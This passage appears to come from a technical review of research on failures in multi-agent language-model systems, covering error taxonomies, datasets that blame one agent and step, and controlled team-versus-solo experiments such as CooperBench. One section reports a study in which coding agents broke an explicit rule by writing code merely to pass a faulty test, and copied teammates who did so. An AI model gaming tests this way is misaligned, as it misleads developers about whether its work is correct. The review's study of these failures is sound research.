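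Next, the model read 50 sampled tags for each heading and proposed five or six labels, and the researchers removed redundant ones by hand. They clustered the tags that didn't fit by turning each tag into a list of numbers, so that tags with similar meanings lie close together, and then grouping the neighbours. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified each cluster as matching an existing label, needing a new one or staying unmapped. The researchers split the largest labels in the same way. The published list has 26 labels, three of which divide into 11 sublabels.

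The researchers chose the six headings in advance, so the debates could not have produced a different set. The prompts also suggested some of the answers. The prompt for tags gives ten examples, including "premature consensus", "answer drift" and "failed recovery", and labels with nearly the same names appear in the final taxonomy. The prompt for cards instructs the model to focus on failures of communication, coordination, orchestration, tool use and recovery, a list that omits faulty reasoning.

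The model's original findings are mostly details about particular failures. For example, groups often do not recover after an agent answers "unknown", and they sometimes treat two different answers as equivalent.

### Errors in failed and successful debates

Pitre and colleagues found recovery failures in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. For comparison, they then labelled 500 successful debates that had also gone beyond one round. The comparison excludes programming tasks and weights the failed debates so that both groups have the same mix of datasets.

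| Heading | All failed debates | Failed debates in the comparison | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 95% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus | 83% | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | 53% | 53% | 14% |
| Tools and evidence | 45% | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning | 43% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | 14% | 18% | 35% |

At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. The label that best separated the two was persistent wrong framing, where agents keep a flawed interpretation after a correction or an alternative has come up. It appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of successes and 71% of failures. The researchers conclude that successful groups of agents also make mistakes but are better at recovering from them.

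Communication errors were the rarest kind in failed debates, although they are the subject of the paper. Only 29 of the 3,211 debates had the label "poor information sharing", probably because the format sends each agent's answer and reasons to all the others, a safeguard that systems with a central supervisor don't have.

### Does "failed to recover" mean more than "failed"?

The 94.9% figure partly reflects how the researchers selected the debates. A standard debate went past the first round only if the agents disagreed, and the researchers kept only debates that ended with a wrong answer. Almost every debate they kept therefore contained a disagreement that didn't lead to the right answer. They also left out the 332 debates that failed in a single round, which makes it less surprising that they found few isolated first-round mistakes.

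The definitions add to the problem. "Failed recovery after disagreement" covers agents that notice a disagreement but don't turn it into a correct final answer. The model gave this label to only 20% of the failures, so it didn't apply the definition mechanically. "Persistent wrong framing" is more common, at 62%, but like MAST's "incorrect verification" it partly depends on the outcome, since a group that kept a correct interpretation just as stubbornly wouldn't get the label.

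The agents' recorded answers provide a check that doesn't depend on labels. Outside the programming tasks, the initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and the group recovered in about a third of these. Groups with a correct initial majority lost it only 9% of the time. About 92% of the wrong final answers therefore came from debates in which the majority was wrong from the start. Each of these debates involves both a first-round mistake and a failure to recover. The rate of reasoning errors may be low because the language model wasn't asked to look for them.

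The successful debates help with only part of this problem. GPT-5.4-nano labelled them without being given the outcome or the correct answer, and it was allowed to report no errors, so a group's success could not lead it to excuse mistakes. But the failed debates kept the labels from their evidence cards, which were written using a prompt that stated the debate had failed. The gap between the two groups therefore reflects differences in both behaviour and prompts. Pitre and colleagues recognise that the prompts differ and interpret only large gaps, but nobody knows how large a gap the prompts alone could produce.

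A smaller, fairer test in the same paper uses 152 pairs of debates, each pair containing one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. One model, gpt-6-luna, labelled both debates without seeing the outcome. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones, whereas in the main comparison this label was 3.5 times as common in failures. Failed recovery after disagreement was also split almost evenly once the researchers had removed the correct answer from its definition.

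The two tests aren't equivalent, because the paired debates include programming tasks and were labelled with a stricter definition of premature consensus. Pairing by question also removes the effect of difficulty, since hard questions might lead to both hasty agreement and wrong answers. The labels are noisy too. When the model labelled premature consensus twice with nearly the same definition, the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.62. Still, the result suggests that much of the original gap came from the prompts or the questions.

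The paired test did not include persistent wrong framing, the category that best separated failed debates from successful ones. A simple way to test it would be to run the outcome-blind prompt on the failed debates as well. For now, there is good evidence that successful debates contain many errors, but much weaker evidence that failed debates are set apart by a failure to recover from them.

This also limits the researchers' warning system, which predicts one round ahead whether an error such as premature consensus will begin. For premature consensus, it was right in 66% of debates, compared with 56% for never giving a warning. But if the error is about as common in debates that reach the correct answer as in those that don't, even an accurate warning is little help in predicting whether the final answer will be wrong.

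### Agreement with human annotators

Three annotators reviewed each of 200 randomly selected failed debates. Before seeing the taxonomy, they described what went wrong in their own words, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its specific labels. When they used the taxonomy, their labels had a Jaccard overlap of 0.82 for the six headings and 0.73 for the specific labels. Against the final human labels, the automatic labels had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.84, respectively.

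These figures look better than they are because some headings apply to nearly every failure. Two annotators who used each heading at the rate in the table's first column, but chose the debates at random, would have an overlap of roughly 0.5. Correcting 0.82 for this chance overlap, as kappa does, gives about 0.6. At the same rates, a program that gave every debate the five most common headings without reading anything would score an F1 of about 0.77.

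The automatic labels clearly do better than that. But the sample contained only failed debates, so the annotators could share the model's tendency to label any wrong answer as a failure to recover.

### Changing one part of the design

Pitre and colleagues also compared systems that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. These results are more reliable than the labels because they are based on whether the answers were right.

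Retrieval made the largest difference. On two datasets whose questions require facts from several documents, access to supporting text cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 33 to 44 percentage points). Premature consensus and wrong framing also became less common, although consensus errors appeared in a larger share of the debates that still failed. So a failure that looks like poor discussion in the log can come from agents lacking the facts.

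Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly change the failure rate, though a small effect remains possible. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a minority that had the right answer. In the raw data, this happened in 11% of debates with three agents and 18% with seven. Some increase is expected, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one agent with the right answer.

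A supervisor made groups switch between answers less often but did not significantly reduce failures. Assigned roles had no detectable effect either. Because one of the roles came with access to the supporting text, roles would have looked very effective without the single-factor comparison. On HotpotQA, one of the two retrieval datasets, teams with roles were right 67% to 76% of the time, compared with 32% to 39% for teams that saw only the question.

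### How many traces are enough?

The researchers drew random samples of the failed debates and counted how many of the 26 labels appeared in them, to see how quickly the number of labels grows with the number of debates.

| Debates sampled | Labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 81% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 500 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 99% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

All six headings appeared within 50 debates. However, this measures how soon a reader would come across labels that already exist, which depends almost entirely on how common they are. If a label applies to a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

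1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Adding up this chance for the 26 labels gives about 83% for a sample of 50, close to the researchers' result. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, one needs about 300 runs if it occurs in 1% of runs and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%.

The curve has to reach 100% at 3,211 debates, so it can't show whether the next thousand would have produced a new label. The researchers had also told the model to drop one-off labels, which makes the list look complete sooner. More debates of the same kind are also no substitute for new tasks. Calculation errors appeared in 26% of failures on the finance questions but in under 3% elsewhere, so even a large collection could have made these errors look unimportant if it had no finance questions.

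Developers often hear that they should start with at least a hundred traces. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that nobody has measured whether this is the right number. As a rough estimate from the formula, a hundred traces will probably include any given failure that occurs in at least 3% of runs.

### A separate taxonomy for each system

Some of the MAST researchers have since developed AdaMAST, which writes a new taxonomy for each system from that system's own traces instead of using one general list (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*). Every taxonomy has the same three headings, based on where a developer would fix the failure: the surrounding software, one agent's role, or the system's knowledge of the subject. A language model writes all the specific labels, or codes. For example, one code for a competitive-programming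 system covers choosing an algorithm that is too slow for the problem's limits.

AdaMAST first identifies the subject and the agents' roles, then proposes codes under each heading and merges duplicates. The model suggests likely software and subject failures before it looks for them in individual traces, and keeps only those that the traces support. In 203 recorded uses, a typical taxonomy shrank from 24 proposed codes to 20.

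Four language models then label five new traces. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy if the models agree on the broad type of failure at an average kappa of at least 0.75 and the codes cover enough of the failures. Otherwise it edits the codes and tries again, for at most five rounds. Five traces is a small sample, and stopping at the first good result makes a taxonomy more likely to pass by chance. The models also discuss their labels, so the labels aren't independent. Cemri and colleagues say this step tests whether judges can apply the codes consistently, not whether the codes are correct.

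In a test of correctness, four models applied an AdaMAST taxonomy to 117 traces from TRAIL, and the results were compared with TRAIL's human labels. Each model agreed with the humans at a kappa of only about 0.3 on TRAIL's 20 specific labels, and 0.54 to 0.74 on its three broad areas. The models agreed much more with one another, at 0.59 to 0.79 on the specific labels.

Cemri and colleagues also report that the AdaMAST codes matched the human labels better than TRAIL's own categories did when the same four models applied both (kappas of 0.68 and 0.52 on the broad areas). That comparison counts a label if any one of the models gave it. When at least two models had to agree, the score for the AdaMAST codes fell to 0.50, so their advantage may depend on the counting rule.

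Broad categories seem to be more reliable in other fields too. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, tested two methods of generating taxonomies automatically from software-engineering data. The generated taxonomies covered roughly 77% to 90% of the categories in human-made ones. But when several language models applied the generated taxonomies, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.49 to 0.65 and tended to fall at the more specific levels.

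### Is a tailored list more useful?

AdaMAST's codes are meant as feedback for improving agents, so they could be useful without matching human labels exactly. In one test, a program repeatedly rewrote a system for solving olympiad problems. The final system solved 91.9% of 655 new problems when AdaMAST feedback guided the rewriting, 89.5% with MAST and 87.9% with free-text criticism. Each figure comes from one run of this process, and another run might rank them differently. Of 50 software bugs, SWE-agent fixed 35 with AdaMAST and 34 with MAST.

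Other tests found little benefit from tailoring. When a judge picked the best of five attempts at a command-line task, codes written for olympiad problems worked as well as the tailored ones for one agent (74.2% and 73.0%). In a small mathematics test, a prose summary of the same diagnosis did no worse than the codes. Cemri and colleagues therefore argue that the main benefit is a vocabulary that developers can write once and reuse, rather than the format.

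A judge's accuracy also depends on how it uses the taxonomy. Two models predicted whether a run had succeeded, with the taxonomy in their prompt. When they had to go through it code by code first, their accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 13 to 24 percentage points. They found real errors in successful runs and wrongly concluded that the runs had failed. The many errors in successful debates could mislead a judge in the same way.

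### Comparing systems that have different lists

Two systems with separate taxonomies can't be compared code by code. AdaMAST taxonomies for six domains had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.14, which rose to 0.50 after the researchers mapped the codes to a common set of general failures. They interpret the low overlap as evidence that no fixed list would be enough. But the model might also divide up the same failures differently each time it writes a taxonomy. Generating two taxonomies for the same system would show how much overlap to expect when the system is the same.

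Work on other kinds of text suggests that the choice of model affects the taxonomy. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) had one model write a taxonomy of reasoning patterns five times, and most themes recurred in at least four of the five. But Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, gave the same interviews to eight models, which averaged between 15 and 25 categories. For workload, one model separated working hours from recovery time and stress, while another used three different categories. A taxonomy can therefore look stable because the same model wrote it every time.

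AdaMAST's fixed headings allow some comparison between systems, but the comparison can be misleading. The taxonomy for a simple mathematics system has no codes for role failures, while the one for competitive programming has 13. A count of zero role failures in the mathematics system therefore doesn't mean that its agents perform their roles well.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) covers errors by single models. ErrorMap generates a new taxonomy for each analysis, while ErrorAtlas is a fixed list of 17 categories for comparing models. Researchers can also merge existing lists. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reduced over 60 categories from 27 papers to six groups. But someone has to decide which categories mean the same thing, and merging can't add distinctions that the original annotators didn't make.

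The same problem arises when one system changes over time. Dar (2026), whose tool *Taxi* clusters the steps of agent runs, warns that an old taxonomy can impose outdated categories on new data. Updating the taxonomy avoids this, but developers must then relabel the old runs to tell whether a failure has become rarer.

Cemri and colleagues used one fixed list of failure codes to compare four versions of their olympiad system. The starting version had 107 labelled failures, and the version improved with AdaMAST had 55. The code for 34 of those 55 was "solver low-quality reasoning", which gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

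## Datasets that name one responsible agent and step

Research on *failure attribution* labels each failed run with the agent and the step that caused the failure, rather than with a type of failure, so developers know where in a long log to look. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, the first such dataset for multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The CaptainAgent algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single task, and each contributed one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One. The tasks are questions that usually require searching the web. Logs from the CaptainAgent systems have at most 10 steps, while some from Magentic-One have 130.

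The labels rely on a counterfactual. Suppose an agent made a mistake at some step of a failed run. Keep everything before that step, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the run continue from there. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, the mistake is a *decisive error* if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the label goes to the earliest.

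In an invented run with two agents, a user asks when a museum closes on Sundays. At step 2, a search agent opens the museum's page and reports 6 pm, the Saturday closing time. At step 3, a checker, whose job is to compare the answer with the page, approves it without checking the page. The system answers 6 pm, so the run fails.

The answer would have been correct if the search agent had read the right line, or if the checker had opened the page and noticed the mistake. Both errors are decisive, but the label names only the search agent because its error at step 2 came before the checker's at step 3. A run that either agent could have corrected gets the same kind of label as a run that only one could have. Who&When is designed to assign each failure to exactly one agent, so it can't be used to measure how often no single agent is at fault.

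The definition is also unclear about what happens after the correction. Suppose the user had also asked for the ticket price, and a third agent got that wrong. Correcting only the search agent or only the third agent would not make the run succeed, so there would be no decisive error. But the paper says the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that all later mistakes disappear too, the first mistake in a run is almost always decisive, even if it was harmless.

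The annotators' written instructions differ from the formula. If several agents made mistakes, the annotators had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, even if it wasn't the earliest. Someone following these instructions could reasonably blame the checker.

### How the experts chose the labels

Three experts on AI agents spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling the runs, about 84 hours in total or 27 minutes per run. They divided the runs among themselves, so each run was first labeled by only one person. Each expert marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any problems.

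This procedure is careful, but it doesn't show how often two experts would have independently chosen the same step. The experts also relied on reading rather than correcting the step and rerunning the system, so a decisive error in Who&When is one whose correction they believed would have prevented the failure.

### Model scores in 2025 and now

The best scores in the original study, both from GPT-4o, were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. The agent score came from giving the model the whole log at once, and the step score came from showing it the log one step at a time. Each figure is an average over the two kinds of system, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the task. The step score was barely better than random guessing, which would average 11.6%.

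Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, report much higher scores. Their method uses handoffs between agents and content that recurs in the log to select the steps that seem to have contributed to the final result. It then gives the model a condensed record of those steps and an overview of the run. The table compares results on all 184 runs when the model also receives the correct answer. The 2025 rows average the original results for the two kinds of system, weighted by number of runs.

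| Method and model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log, GPT-4o (2025) | 55% | 10% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | 35% | 20% |
| Whole log, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 66% | 28% |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 70% | 46% |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | 66% | 47% |

The whole-log method found the right step nearly three times as often with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as with GPT-4o, so the poor scores in 2025 were partly due to weak models. Long logs are still difficult. Claude found the right step in only two of the 58 Magentic-One runs when it read the whole log at once, and in 19 with CoLFA.

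### Do experts blame the same step?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* gives another explanation for the low scores, arguing that Who&When accepts only one answer where several are reasonable. For the paper's own dataset, MP-Bench, three hired specialists independently read 289 logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. They could mark any number of steps as having led to the failure, and for each one they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. This took about 115 hours per person.

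| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| One | 56.1% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| All three | 16.2% |

The researchers also report that two experts can differ in up to about 60% of cases. It would be easy to read this as 60% of runs, but the table suggests that it means 60% of the marked steps. When one or two of the experts marked a step, two of the three possible pairs of experts disagree about it. The average disagreement between a pair is then

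⅔ × (56.1% + 27.8%) ≈ 56%

which fits a maximum of about 60%.

The experts could agree a lot about each run and still produce figures like these. For example, every run might have six marked steps: one marked by all three experts, two by two of them, and three by only one. Just 17% of the marked steps would be unanimous, but all three experts would agree on one step in every run. The experts can also differ because one marks more minor mistakes than another. Nobody asked them to pick the earliest or most important step, so the table doesn't show how often they would have given different answers to the question in Who&When.

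Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *LongRCA Bench*. They collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from tasks such as travel planning and software repair. The annotators, 22 computer science students, had to name one responsible role and one step for each run. In the main round of labelling, at least two students independently labelled 294 of the runs.

Pairs of students chose the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. Most disagreements about the step were large, with 38% of all pairs choosing steps more than 20 apart. When two students blamed the same role, they still chose the same step only 59% of the time. So people often disagree when they have to give a single answer, at least for long runs.

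This disagreement explains only part of the low model scores. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the official step in 24% of all 1,140 runs. On the runs with several annotators, it matched the step chosen by a randomly selected annotator 23.5% of the time. Almost all of these runs had exactly two annotators, so accepting either annotator's answer could at most double the score to about 47%, which is still less than half.

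The MP-Bench researchers also asked language models, three times each, which steps had caused a failure, and ranked the steps by how often each model named them. They compared these rankings with one based on the experts' votes using nDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for putting the steps with the most votes at the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the shorter CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking.

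The model clearly does much better than chance. But these scores and the 2025 results differ in the models, logs, number of attempts and measure used, so comparing them can't show that requiring a single answer caused the difference. A fairer test would score the same model answers with both measures.

The researchers also suggest that a model's varied answers reflect different perspectives, as the experts' answers do. Some of that variation may just be error. Different models disagreed with one another much more than repeated answers from one model did. Combining one answer from each of three models also worked better than asking the best single model three times (up to 0.50 against 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs).

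### Are consensus labels still useful?

A label can be useful for debugging even if it isn't the only reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* itself recommends that developers first fix the steps that all the experts marked. The vote count also shows how contested a label is. In Who&When, the experts talked until they agreed, so a label doesn't show whether the mistake was obvious or they argued about it at length.

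Labels can also be useful in aggregate. The three methods in the original Who&When study were often wrong about individual Magentic-One runs, but all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first, but it doesn't show whether improving that agent would help. Luo and colleagues say they have not tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies makes the runs succeed.

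Totals also depend on the rule for assigning blame. If the label always goes to the earliest error, a system whose checker misses many errors will appear to have bad search agents and a checker that is rarely at fault.

### Different rules blame different agents

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, made nearly the opposite choice for TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failures. They blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If a verifier should have caught an earlier error but missed it, they blame the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until then.

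In LongRCA Bench, the root cause is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which no agent later repaired, even if a verifier missed the error. When one agent gives another an instruction that already contains the error and the recipient carries it out, the instruction is the root cause. If the recipient departs from the instruction or adds an error of its own, the recipient's step is the root cause.

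*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) allows more than one responsible agent. Its method starts with a list of error types and has a language model judge whether the whole log supports each one. The model then identifies the agents responsible. The method outputs agent-error pairs, so a run can have several errors and an error can have several responsible agents.

Applied to the museum question, these rules give different answers.

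| Source of the rule | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, formula | Search agent |
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, instructions to annotators | The agent whose mistake seems more serious |
| Chen and colleagues | Checker |
| Zhang and colleagues | Search agent |
| Qiao and colleagues | Possibly both, each with its own error |

A travel plan in LongRCA Bench is a real example of the same ambiguity. The user wanted a three-day trip for at most $1,200. The accommodation agent read nightly prices as totals for two nights, and a verifier approved the budget. The manager later corrected a separate arithmetic error but kept the wrong room price. The flights and the room alone cost $1,230. Zhang and colleagues blame the accommodation agent, but under the TraceElephant rule the blame would probably fall on the verifier.

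Even the exact step is partly arbitrary in this case. The accommodation agent recorded five properties in one output, which the log splits into steps 73 to 77. The official label is step 73, but the property that the system later booked is recorded in step 74. A model that answered 74 would get no credit under exact-match scoring, even though it had found the price that caused the budget overrun.

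The price error might not count as decisive in Who&When. The official evaluation found common-sense failures in the plan and did not run the budget test, so the run might still have failed with the correct price.

The TraceElephant rule is hard to apply because, formally, failure is inevitable only when no possible continuation could succeed. In the museum example, the system could still have reopened the page after the checker's approval, so a strict reading would put the failure at the moment the system sent its answer. Annotators have to decide which chances of recovery count, and Chen and colleagues tell them to consider each agent's role.

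Their three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before discussing their labels. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, so these figures can't be compared directly with the students' 66% and 40%. It's also unclear how many runs the alpha figures cover. The paper says the annotators divided the runs among themselves, but measuring agreement requires at least two people to label the same run.

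### What a single label leaves out

Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures (about 39 runs), because the logs leave out what each agent saw before it acted. The Who&When experts still had to choose an agent and a step for every run. On TraceElephant, which includes this information, GPT-4o found the right step in 30% of runs when given the full record and in 17% when given only the agents' outputs.

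LongRCA Bench also requires an answer for every run, and the responsible role must be one that appears in the log. In 68 of the 1,140 runs, the label is the computer terminal, which executes commands, and in four it is the human. The team reviewed 1,200 runs and removed 60 in which the blame remained ambiguous, the labels were invalid or the evidence was too weak. Removing ambiguous cases makes sense for a test of accuracy, but it excludes some of the runs most relevant to whether failures have a single cause.

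VerifyMAS allows more than one culprit but doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that every failed run has at least one correct agent-error pair, so it has no label for a failure in which each agent acted reasonably. Qiao and colleagues tested it on two datasets, Who&When and Aegis-Bench. Who&When gives no credit for a second correct name, and the labels in Aegis-Bench come from an automated process rather than from experts.

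Reruns could replace some of these judgements with evidence. Chen and colleagues had a model propose up to three suspect steps, replayed the run to each one, and changed the agent's input so that it would avoid the suspected mistake. This raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. But they checked only the three steps after each correction instead of letting the run finish. They reasoned that many failures came from the system's design, so even a good correction might not lead to success. In such a run, an annotator can identify a real mistake that does not count as a decisive error, because correcting it would not make the run succeed.

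## Experiments that vary the interaction between agents

To test how interaction between agents affects success, researchers keep the model and the task the same, change only whether or how the agents interact, and compare success rates over many runs. If nothing else differs, the interaction caused any difference in success rates. Someone reading the log of a failed run can only estimate what would have happened if the agents had worked differently. Pitre and colleagues applied this method to debates by changing one part of the design at a time.

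These experiments usually compare a team with a single agent that does the whole job. The comparison measures an average effect, so it can show how many extra failures teamwork causes, but not which runs failed because of it. It also can't rule out that an individual agent was at fault, because an agent may make a mistake in a team that it wouldn't have made alone.

### What a fair comparison needs

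For a fair comparison, the single agent needs the same tools and information as the team. If only the team can search the web, its advantage may come from the search. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a theorem by Ao and colleagues on this point. When two designs differ in tools, retrieved text or transcript length as well as coordination, researchers cannot attribute a difference in scores to coordination.

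Compute is harder to equalise, because three agents make at least three model calls. With the same compute, a single agent could solve the problem three times and take a majority vote. A test of whether a team justifies its extra compute should include that comparison. If a team uses more compute than a single agent and still does worse, though, the difference in compute strengthens the case against the team.

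The instructions must also match across the conditions being compared. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty.

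One extra sentence in the team instructions was enough to explain the higher rate of cheating in teams, without any effect of teamwork. It said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated.

Other experiments in the study changed what agents saw of their teammates' work, and this did affect their behavior. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Each cheating agent still broke a rule it had been given, so both the interaction and the individual agent contributed to these failures.

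### CooperBench: two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features to add to the same code. The features usually require changes to the same lines, but they are compatible, which the researchers proved by writing a joint solution. In one task, both features add an option to a function that groups items in a list. One option makes the grouping case-sensitive, and the other reverses the order of the groups.

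In the paired condition, each agent implements one feature in its own copy of the code, and the agents can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent implements both features. The table shows the results for five models from 2025, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

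| Model | Success alone | Success as a pair | Solo success lost | Extra failures, as a share of the pair's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% | 2% |

The paper reports an overall loss of 30% in the abstract, around 50% for the leading models in the introduction, and 41% in an appendix that weights each difficulty level equally. The raw counts for all five models give 46%.

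The last column shows the share of the pair's failures added by working in pairs. GPT-5 failed 337 tasks alone and 469 as a pair, so pairing added 132 failures, or 28% of the pair's total. Over all five models the share is 18%. These are minimum figures because a pair may also solve some tasks that the single agent fails, which offsets some of the failures that pairing adds. Still, success can fall sharply even if most of the tasks a pair fails are ones the model couldn't do alone either.

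The pairs probably had enough compute. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, giving a pair 200 in total, and raising the limit didn't help. But the single agent could read both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair saw only its own. It could also test the two features together before finishing, and its work didn't need merging. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of dividing the information, separating the workspaces and merging the results.

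In a second comparison, Khatua and colleagues ran the pairs again without the messaging tool. Average success was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, a difference well within chance. Agents that could send messages had fewer merge conflicts, but they didn't finish more tasks. On balance, the extra failures came from dividing the work rather than from bad messages, because pairs that couldn't send any did just as badly. Being able to send messages didn't make up for the division.

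In the grouping task, for example, the agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One of them then reported that the case-sensitivity option was on by default, when it should have been off. Neither noticed the mistake. The researchers describe this as a failure to coordinate on what to build, rather than where to build it, and say that one message about the default would have prevented it. An annotator could equally blame the agent that got the default wrong.

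The team also tried larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature, some decline was inevitable because more features had to pass. If the features were independent and equally difficult, success would have fallen to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual decline was steeper, though the sample is small.

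### Coordination failure or bad code?

Khatua and colleagues distinguished coordination failures from implementation failures, in which one agent delivers incomplete or faulty code. For each failed run, they examined the agents' conversation, each agent's code changes, and the results of the merge and the tests. They counted a run as a coordination failure only if the conversation contained explicit evidence of one. If the evidence was only in the code or an error message, they counted the run as an implementation failure.

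The rule stops annotators from inferring a breakdown in teamwork whenever merged code doesn't work. But it makes the category depend on what the agents wrote. Every failure in the runs without messages would count as an implementation failure, even though the pairs did no better or worse than before. In one of the researchers' own examples, the agents sent no messages and the merged code failed because of a circular import. The researchers class this as a coordination failure, so a lack of messages can sometimes count as evidence of one.

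GPT-5 applied the finished scheme to all the failed pairs. Human experts independently labelled 50 randomly chosen runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48 (96%, 95% confidence interval 86% to 99%). This is better evidence than 96% agreement on a rare yes-or-no label, where chance agreement would be high. The scheme has ten symptoms, and if no label covered more than half the runs, chance agreement would be at most 50% and kappa at least 0.92.

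That is a surprisingly high figure for this field. One reason may be that the judge had to support each label with short pieces of evidence. The check covers only the symptoms, such as both agents implementing the same thing or one of them leaving a question unanswered. The researchers assigned underlying causes by hand in a separate set of 50 failed runs:

- In 42%, an agent announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't.
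- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information or decisions they needed.

They report no agreement figures for these causes, and with 50 runs the 42% could easily be anything from 29% to 56%.

Some of the study's advice comes from correlations within the paired runs. Pairs that opened with a plan had merge conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for the others. The agents chose whether to plan, so the difference may arise because pairs planned more on easier tasks. The pattern was similar at most levels of difficulty, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

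### The Collaboration Tax: one puzzle in two halves

CooperBench changes several things at once when it replaces one agent with two. *The Collaboration Tax* includes a control that separates some of them. Its 32 tasks are puzzles such as finding a path through a maze, answering questions about a family tree or scheduling meetings. The researchers split each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which is enough to solve it, and give one view to each of two copies of a model. The copies exchange messages until one of them submits an answer, which receives a score from 0 to 1. The "tax" is the difference between the score of a single agent with the whole puzzle and the score of the pair:

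tax = solo score − pair score

The pairs lost an average of 28% of the solo score across 11 models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. The loss was 44% on spatial puzzles, 24% on questions about relationships and 15% on constraint problems such as scheduling. More capable models lost less. The weakest lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5 lost about 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better as pairs than alone on the constraint problems.

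Two partial views may be harder to use than one complete puzzle, even for an agent that has both, so the researchers gave both partial views to an agent working alone.

| | Spatial | Relationships | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One agent, both partial views | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Two agents, one view each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

A single agent's performance dropped very little when it had to combine the views. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when the views went to different agents. This is the best evidence in the study that interaction causes failures, because the single agent in the middle row has the same information as the two agents combined.

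The researchers also gave the solo agents an extra step to review and possibly revise their answer, because a pair gets several rounds of messages. This review made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's solo score from 0.899 to 0.945. Two copies of Claude scored 0.869, so the review accounts for more than half of Claude's tax of 0.076. Removing the review would make the tax smaller, because the solo score would be lower. The paper mistakenly argues that removing it would, if anything, make the tax larger.

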